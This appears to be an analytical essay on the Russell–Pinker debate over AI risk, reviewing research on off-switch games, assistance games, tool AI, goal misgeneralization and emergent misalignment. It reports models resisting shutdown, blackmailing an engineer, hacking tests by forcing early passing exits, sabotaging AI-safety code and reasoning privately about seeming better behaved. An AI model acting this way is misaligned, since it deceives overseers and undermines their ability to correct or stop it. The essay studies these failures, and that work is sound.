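A machine that learns what people want will lose its uncertainty about it. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from a person, her objections give it no new information, so it has no reason to heed them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference."

One reply is that a machine can safely stop asking her once it has learned what she wants, since asking would only add her mistakes to its own good judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, however, that even a machine that knows exactly what she wants may lack some fact about the world that she knows. People outside the machine also can't easily tell whether a confident machine is right or wrong, and they want the off switch mainly for when it is wrong.

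Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a machine without a fixed objective is programmed incorrectly. In one example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on something about her preferences that only she knows. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the machine to read the −50 as +54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2 and can only interpret her protests as a mistake. She therefore loses 50 in one case out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the machine.

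An off switch helps the human only if engineers hard-code the machine to obey the command to shut down without working out whether it should. Otherwise, a faulty machine dismisses the command as more mistaken advice. With the hard-coding, she can request the safe action and shut down any machine that does something else, for an average gain of 0.9. A faulty machine might still avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but found no satisfactory reward. A large one makes even a sound machine shut down when it should be working, and one that makes shutting down exactly as valuable as working leaves the machine ready to bypass the switch for any trivial gain.

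Carey disputes the off-switch theorem's assumption that the machine starts with a correct model of what people might want, though not the theorem itself. He thinks it is more realistic to rely on one small, carefully checked shutdown module than on all of the machine's beliefs being free of errors. Russell notes in his 2022 essay that such guarantees need assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs. Still, the theorem is mainly reassuring for machines that engineers have built well, and Russell's original worry was about engineers leaving something out.

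Even moderately wrong initial beliefs can lead a robot to build the wrong thing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, a person who wants the first shape must put a block on the side, while one who wants the second could equally well put it on the side or on top. Suppose she wants the first shape and puts the block on the side. If the robot had given the first shape a probability *b*, it should now give it 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 30 percent, it reaches only about 46 percent, so it still expects the second shape and finishes that one. Whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second shape, nothing she can do at that point will stop it from building the wrong one.

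That robot interprets her move as if she were working alone. If it assumes that she is trying to tell it something, it can infer that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the second shape, so it learns which shape she wants in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a special class of games. Other researchers have objected that real people may not be trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads her actions this way is at least more responsive to them.

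A machine may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a case where each of them sees only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the machine new reasons to disable its switch. According to the paper, telling the person more or the machine less can backfire and make the machine less willing to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter version of what Carey wanted. A shutdown instruction would take absolute priority over the machine's other aims, so no amount of useful work could outweigh it. Today's language models don't reliably work like this. Benavoli and colleagues note that in the shutdown experiments described earlier, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the standing instructions there are supposed to take precedence. Absolute priority for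 shutdown would be more practical than most absolute limits, since it would apply only after somebody had given the order. But the rule would still have to cover a machine that acts beforehand to keep the order from arriving.

### Whose preferences, and when?

Under the third principle, the machine learns what people want from their behavior, which is often a bad guide. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs a good account of how people think and make mistakes, and psychologists don't yet have a complete one. A gap in that account could mislead the machine much as a gap in an objective would.

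*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a deeper objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some human values can't be measured against each other. If he is right, people have no "true utility function" for the machine to discover. Designing a machine to be uncertain about which function a person has still assumes that she has one.

Benavoli and colleagues accept part of this and try to build it in. They consider people who have to choose between two options they can't compare. Such people may choose one today and the other tomorrow, so a machine that assumes a complete ranking will take them for irrational. A machine has less reason to defer to people who look irrational, as the off-switch game shows. Their remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to let the machine represent that answer. The machine still needs some way to act when people can't choose,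 and Eckersley's similar proposal had trouble with this.

People's preferences also conflict. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is useful because she experiences the good or bad result herself. Suppose she asks the robot to organize a loud party worth +10 to her and −20 to her neighbors. She will let it go ahead every time, and the robot's uncertainty about her preferences won't protect the neighbors. The robot would have to take their preferences into account too, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued about how to do that without settling it. Some people also want to hurt others, and Russell told Quanta Magazine he had a gut feeling that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight.

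Russell raised another difficulty himself when he described his proposal to Pinker. People's preferences change, and a machine that has to satisfy them could do so by changing them. Suppose somebody wants a mountain trip that is worth 10 to her, and the machine has an even chance of arranging it. The machine could instead talk her into loving walks in the park, which it can always arrange. A walk is worth 2 to her now and would be worth 8 afterward. If the machine goes by the preferences she ends up with, it will persuade her, because persuasion scores 8 and trying for the mountain trip scores 5 on average. Persuasion scores only 2 by her current preferences, so a machine that goes by those will try for the trip and not change her tastes.

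A machine that went by today's preferences would hold people to opinions they might be glad to outgrow, although this approach looks safer. Russell said on the podcast that nobody can prevent the problem completely, because anything a machine does has some effect on what people want. He has suggested having machines learn people's "meta-preferences", his term for the kinds of change they find acceptable. But those can change too, and he told Pinker that "We don't know the answer" to the question of which changes are reasonable.

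These objections mean that Russell has replaced one hard specification problem with several others. He admits this and calls them open research problems. The objections don't make a fixed, wrong objective any more attractive, and an uncertain machine still gives people more chances to correct it, provided that it is uncertain about the right things.

### From hotel rooms to Minecraft

Earlier studies of assistance games considered fewer than 20 possible goals, because the calculations quickly become intractable. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, developed an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans. Their assistance game allows more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

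With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing. It earned a point for each correct block and lost one for each wrong block, and since it didn't know what the person was building, most of its early blocks were wrong. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. The change seemed sensible, but it introduced the kind of misspecified objective that the research was meant to avoid.

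The successful method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. A simulated person needed about 245 actions per house when working alone and about 179 with the assistant, which built roughly a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced the number by only about four.

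Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove the other wrong ones. Russell hoped for this behavior, but the assistant showed it on an easy kind of problem. A Minecraft house has an exact plan, which the person can see and the researchers used to score the assistant during training. Nobody has a plan like that for what people want in general. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

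*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to cooperate over many rounds. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models that have to decide when to ask the user what she meant. Its assistant describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and works with an imperfect model of the user, as it would have to in practice.

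No leading developer is known to train its main models by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues call *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) part of the dominant approach, and they leave applying their own method to language models for future work. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, another program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model to score well on those predictions. This follows Russell's third principle, because the information comes from human behavior. It mostly doesn't follow the second, because the predicted score becomes the objective, and the model learns to get high scores instead of staying unsure about what the user wants. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 shows how this can go wrong.

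Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a chatbot with their method. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it might still gain by fooling the judge, so training would still depend on a fallible score.

### Tools instead of agents

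By the time of the podcast, the engineer Eric Drexler had already developed a version of Pinker's alternative, building tools for specific problems. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people could get everything they want from superintelligence out of a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources. He called this "comprehensive AI services". To build a bridge, people might ask one service for designs, a second to look for weaknesses in them and a third to estimate the cost, and then choose a design themselves. None of the services would have a goal that depended on the bridge getting built. Other services could develop new ones, so even progress in AI wouldn't require a general agent.

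Drexler takes powerful AI much more seriously than Pinker does, which makes his version harder for Russell to dismiss. A service with a badly chosen objective could still do harm, but only within its task, and people would have several chances to catch the problem. That protection depends on people continuing to make the decisions between tasks. A company that connects the services so that each one's output automatically starts the next has built something very like an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that companies would have good reason to do this, because a system that acts for itself is faster and can learn from what it tries.

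Bengio, who had tried to mediate between Russell and LeCun in 2019, later made a proposal that shares Russell's worry but adopts Pinker's remedy. In 2020 he had told Quanta Magazine that deep learning could implement Russell's approach, given more research. By February 2025 he and his colleagues were arguing that companies should stop trying to build ever more capable agents, and they proposed a non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", as a safer path. One part of it would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Like Russell's machine, it would keep track of its uncertainty, holding on to every theory that fits the evidence. But it wouldn't try to satisfy anybody's preferences, as Russell's would, or to bring about any state of the world. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

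Such a system could help human scientists and also guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. At Pinker's dam, it would predict the flood and keep the gates shut. But people still have to say what counts as harm, and a guard that checks only listed harms won't protect the color of the sky if nobody thinks to list it. It would be better to have the guard predict whether people would object to the result, since that covers things nobody listed. Its safety would then depend on how well it predicts objections, especially to plans unlike any it has seen.

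Bengio's design gives Scientist AI no goals of its own, but a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. As of 2026, nobody has shown that a system like Scientist AI can match the capabilities of the leading agents.

Commercial developers have been moving the other way. Early in 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs software. Benavoli and colleagues take their main example from customer service, where companies already use agents that can decide whether to give a customer a refund. Such an agent can pay at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. The third option costs a little but provides information, much like asking before booking the hotel room. But the company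 saves money only if the agent settles most cases without consulting anybody, and the same is true of a programming agent that works overnight. This is a practical obstacle to both Russell's proposal and Pinker's, because customers pay for agents partly to avoid answering questions.

Companies can still fall back on something like Pinker's remedy. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily paused tool use by its most capable models, which took away their means of acting, and no one had to work out their objectives first.

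## Is this account less anthropomorphic, and does it fit today's AI?

Russell intends his argument to hold even if the machine has no human psychology. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), addressed to a United States Senate forum, he complained that films and thousands of news articles treat the unexpected emergence of consciousness as the main danger. He wrote that the problem is the machine's competence, as it is for a person who loses at chess to a better program.

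The argument also doesn't depend on hatred or ambition, since the coffee robot disables a human in order to get the coffee. But Russell still assumes a machine that has a goal, plans how to reach it and ranks outcomes consistently. In his 2022 essay, he defines an agent as something that perceives and acts, and applies the word to people, robots, software and corporations. The theory of how an agent should choose began in economics and philosophy as an account of human choice. A critic can therefore say that Russell still models the machine on a human, but an unusually single-minded one instead of an emotional one.

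The psychologist Iris Berent thinks it is a mistake to credit a machine with agency. In her 2020 Los Angeles Times article, *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, she argued that people instinctively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds. A Roomba fits neither category, so people attribute a mind to it and then start to fear it, as their ancestors feared the golem. Berent concedes that this doesn't make a robot rebellion impossible. Her account may explain why stories about one are popular, but it doesn't bear on Russell's premises, which anyone can check without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

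### Chiang's corporate self-portrait

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang sees a different human model behind the fear. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and, to pick more of them, destroys civilization and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says every technology startup would like to do the same, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he writes, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Salon (2017) quoted his line that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

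The excerpts in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future* (2022) add that Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary machines could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them are capable of such insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

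Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that a badly directed AI would resemble a badly directed company, since evolution, markets and electoral politics all optimize for something other than human welfare. But he rejected the conclusion drawn from this resemblance, noting that nobody would call fusion power impossible because power plants would resemble stars. He also disputed the history, arguing that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky before technology billionaires took it up. Russell uses the comparison as a warning, as he did with the fossil fuel industry on the podcast.

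Alexander is right that the origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true. But Chiang also wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans. As a commenter on Alexander's post noticed, this is a real objection to expecting a relentless maximizer. Russell's answer is that engineers build maximizers because they follow the standard model. That was a good answer for the Go programs of 2017, but it is less convincing for systems that learn by imitating text.

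### What it means to say that a machine has a goal

Russell can also reply that the word "goal" implies less about human-like psychology than Chiang and Berent think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. With a chess program, one could in principle trace the electricity through the chips (the physical stance), or read the code and assume it works as designed (the design stance). One could also treat the program as if it wanted to win and knew the position on the board, then work out what such a player would do (the *intentional stance*). Only the intentional stance is useful to someone playing against the program, and it requires no claim about what the program feels.

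On this view, saying that a machine has a goal means predicting that it will keep reaching the same result by different routes as its circumstances change. If an opponent blocks one attack, the chess program will find another. The worry about a misspecified objective requires only this kind of behavior, so Berent's charge of projection fails wherever the prediction is correct.

But if a system pursues one result today and another tomorrow, or changes course when someone rewords the request, assuming it has a single goal will lead us to mispredict what it does next. Dennett's defense therefore works much better for AlphaGo than for a chatbot.

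### The program that ran past the coin

Even when a machine behaves as if it had a goal, the goal may not be the one its engineers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. They rewarded their program only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and afterwards they put it in random places.

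The program still ran and jumped skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the program keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Throughout training, moving right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure much as Dennett would. They ask whether the behavior is more probable if the program is maximizing some reward than if it is following a policy not optimized for anything. Suppose the program runs past the coin to the end in ten levels out of ten. If it were pursuing the coin but failed one time in ten, the chance of that record would be one in ten billion. If it were pursuing the end of the level and failed equally often, the chance would be about 35 percent.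 If it were following a policy that reached the end half the time by luck, the chance would be about one in a thousand. The best of these three explanations is that it is pursuing the end of the level, though there could be others. Langosco and colleagues considered whether the goal was a tall wall facing left, and ran further tests that favored "move right".

Other researchers reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and also found that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) shows that the measurement needs care, because a program can reach the coin by accident. Its standard program got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

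The reward in this experiment included everything the engineers cared about, so this isn't the King Midas problem. Russell's first premise, that a machine chooses the actions that score best on the objective people gave it, is false for this program once the coin moves.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. An instrumental subgoal such as staying switched on could in principle become an end in the same way, and the machine would then resist shutdown even when resisting no longer helped with its task.

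The remedy gives Pinker's view some support. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. But someone had to notice that the coin was otherwise always at the right-hand end. That is obvious in a video game, at least afterward, whereas training data drawn from all of human writing contains more such coincidences than anyone could list.

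Russell's remedy, a machine that asks when it is unsure, has a problem here too. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun program ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on its internal state, the program asked only after it had made mistakes. Their investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, and a machine that doesn't represent the coin can't be unsure whether people want it.

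### Can developers choose the goal at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares turned this kind of failure into a general argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports their claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. One reason they give is that training selects for behavior, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. Developers' choice of what to reward therefore doesn't determine which of those goals the machine ends up with.

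Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who ate well, and a taste for sugar and fat helped people do that while both were scarce, but not once they had invented Oreos and Doritos. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what training favored became a large one as technology improved. "You don't get what you train for," he said. The book adds that the result is hard to foresee. An alien who knew how our ancestors lived might have guessed that we would love fatty meat, but probably not ice cream.

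This claim is more pessimistic than Russell's. He thinks people will write the wrong objective, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a perfect objective, rewarded without error, might produce a machine that pursues something else. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes Russell as saying that Yudkowsky and Soares see no way to make a superintelligent system safe, but that he thinks "it can be done", though by a long and difficult path that the industry isn't following.

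The analogy with evolution leaves out the developers, who, unlike evolution, can examine what they have produced and change the training if they dislike it. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has suggested selective breeding as a closer comparison. People who bred animals for friendliness and kept checking the results might get quite far before the method stopped working. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that the danger is real but finds the core argument much too weak to justify the more than 98 percent confidence that the paper attributes to Yudkowsky.

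The CoinRun result supports the critics on this. If changing 2 percent of the levels can largely repair a goal, developers have a good deal of influence over goals. But they have no way to confirm that the repair worked in situations they haven't tried, and a powerful system would eventually meet many such situations.

### Nobody writes down a chatbot's objective

Language models fit Russell's picture less well than game-playing programs do. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. Then they adjust it with reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of its answers and scores on tasks that a program can check. Neither step involves writing out what the finished model should bring about in the world. Companies do publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these affect a model only through the training built around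 them.

Russell recognized the problem in his Senate statement, where he wrote that the situation with language models is worse than the King Midas problem because "we don't even know what their objectives are". People who have stated a wrong objective can at least read it and look for the mistake.

We can't infer a model's goal from the score used in training either. The first stage of training rewards accurate predictions of text. A model that pursued that score as a goal might encourage users to write more predictable sentences, but chatbots don't appear to do this. Training on a score changes how a network behaves, and experiments are needed to find out whether that behavior amounts to pursuing the score or any other goal.

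### Hostility from insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. It sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and sometimes gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

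The study's controls are its most informative part. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the study, notes that the effect did not arise when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples contained the same kind of flawed code, but differed in what the code implied about whoever had written it.

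A simple calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose a reader is initially 99 percent sure that a programmer is honest. An honest programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of ten, and a malicious one in nine out of ten. The reader should put the chance of malice at about 8 percent after one flawed program, 45 percent after two and 88 percent after three. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, honest and malicious programmers would both supply it, so the reader learns nothing about the programmer's honesty. The human writing used to train a language model includes malicious people talking about many subjects. If training on bad code makes the model write more like such a person, its answers about politics will change too. Training can have this effect even if the model doesn't reason as the reader does.

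Some later evidence supports this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage from narrow training was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the training predicted how badly it would later do on particular questions. This suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version of the experiment without training. The researchers showed a model eight examples of harmful advice and then asked it unrelated questions. When they presented the examples as demonstrations for the model to continue, 32.4 percent of its scored answers were misaligned after bad financial advice and 33.8 percent after bad sports advice. When they presented the same content as documents, the rates were 0.7 and 1.0 percent.

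The effect has been weak or inconsistent in some studies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 openly available models consistently became misaligned, and a study by Dickson that found misalignment rates well under 1 percent. Dickson also found that the educational version raised misalignment significantly above its starting level, so the contrast that makes the reader's calculation persuasive isn't always there.

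*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that this depended largely on the length of the responses. After correcting for length, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behavior. They suspect that some of the reported misalignment reflects quirks of the data and the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still calls the effect robust across model families and sizes, though it says the cause remains contested.

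The effect seems real, and its size clearly depends a great deal on the model, the data and the questions. It doesn't fit either of Pinker's scenarios neatly. Nobody instructed the model to be hostile, and hostility didn't help it write insecure code, so the hostility wasn't a means to a goal. It also didn't come from intelligence alone, as in the will-to-power scenario. It most likely came from human writing, which includes many villains.

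The model also doesn't behave like a superoptimizer. A machine with a fixed ranking of outcomes wouldn't give misaligned answers about one time in five and harmless ones the rest of the time. It also wouldn't go from 32 percent to 1 percent because somebody called the same text a document. The intentional stance still works for such a model, but one must first predict which character it will play, then ask what that character would want.

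### From cheating to sabotage

Training on insecure code is artificial. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that similar damage could come from reward hacking, which happens in ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with the signal that every test has passed. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to such tricks.

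The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behavior got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned privately about how to appear better behaved than it was, though nobody had rewarded either behavior.

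Standard training on human feedback only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved on more complicated tasks in which it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The educational examples in Betley's study work in much the same way, because cheating with permission isn't a sign of dishonesty.

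The rates don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where they would work. Anthropic also said it didn't consider the resulting models dangerous, because ordinary safety tests could easily detect their bad behavior.

Still, the study connects a misspecified objective to behavior that looks like malice, two things that Russell and Pinker both kept apart. The objective was misspecified in Russell's sense, because the score counted passing the tests when the developers wanted working code. Pinker's collateral-damage scenario would end with bad code, but the model went on to deceive people and undermine their work, which looks much more like malice than a side effect. A developer who accepts Russell's argument and watches only for harm that raises the score would have missed this behavior.

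### Russell on "imitation humans"

Russell began to describe a more humanlike danger in 2023. He told the World Economic Forum that people speak and write in pursuit of goals, such as winning office or persuading someone to marry them. A system with the same goals would be good at producing the same kind of text, so he called it "a reasonable assumption" that training on human text gives models goals of their own. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages trying to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, even after Roose changed the subject to buying a rake. Russell admitted there could be other explanations.

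In a lecture partly transcribed as *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell said that "imitation learning is not alignment", because a machine that picked up human goals wouldn't necessarily be on humanity's side. Some goals are *common*, meaning that everyone is content no matter who achieves them, so it is good if a machine learns from people to want less climate change. Others are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. Russell wants to drink coffee, and a helpful robot would learn to make him a cup, but a robot that copied him would drink the coffee itself.

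Self-preservation and the wish for power are both indexical goals. By November 2026 Russell was saying that machines had acquired the first and would probably acquire the second. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference that developers are now producing "imitation humans". He argued that the people whose writing these systems learn from want to be rich, stay alive and gain power, so imitation will probably produce machines with the same objectives. *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, also in the Hindustan Times, quotes him as saying that AI systems "have objectives of their own".

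This is a considerable change from 2019, when Russell's coffee robot had no survival instinct and he told LeCun that it didn't need one. It is also in tension with his 2020 complaint that no serious thinker about existential risk believed the will-to-power scenario. He still doesn't claim that intelligence by itself produces a wish to dominate, but he now expects the wish to arise in another way.

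The change weakens one of Pinker's best arguments. He had said that designed systems need not inherit human ambition, any more than jet planes need behave like eagles. But developers train language models to imitate human writing, which has no parallel in how jets are built, and the models could pick up some human drives that nobody chose to give them. Pinker's 2024 assurance that a designed system "wants what we tell it to want" is also hard to reconcile with a model that praised the enslavement of humans without being told to.

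Pinker can reasonably reply that human writing also records kindness, fairness and a great deal of disapproval of tyrants, so an imitation of people should pick up their scruples along with their ambition. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make this argument more carefully in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would let it die out. A machine that accurately imitated humans would therefore be very unlikely to do either. They also explain why they think six published arguments to the contrary fail.

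Their conclusion covers systems trained only to imitate people. Commercial models also go through reinforcement learning, which pushes them away from what a person would write and toward whatever scores well. The Anthropic study shows how that can go wrong even when the model started from human text. Companies can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which is impossible with a would-be tyrant.

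The evidence doesn't undermine Russell's original argument about what a powerful optimizer with a wrong objective would do. But it weakens his claim that the danger has nothing to do with human motives, and he now has two accounts of the danger to defend. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he still said that the standard model fails in the real world because people can't put everything that matters into one measure of performance. Even a complete measure wouldn't remove a drive that an AI model had picked up from novels and chat rooms.

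The two accounts also make different predictions about shutdown. If a model resists only because staying on helps with its task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished or somebody else has taken it over, whereas a copied survival instinct would persist. At the conference, Russell said "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong instinct of this kind, and he cited tests in which a model blackmailed the engineer who was going to switch it off. Those tests don't show which account is right, because the model might have been protecting its assignment or acting out a familiar kind of story. Palisade Research came closer to distinguishing the two accounts in 2025, when it found that models were more likely to resist if the instructions said they would never run again. Permanence shouldn't matter much to a model that resists only to finish its current task, but it matters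 a great deal to people and to the characters they write about.
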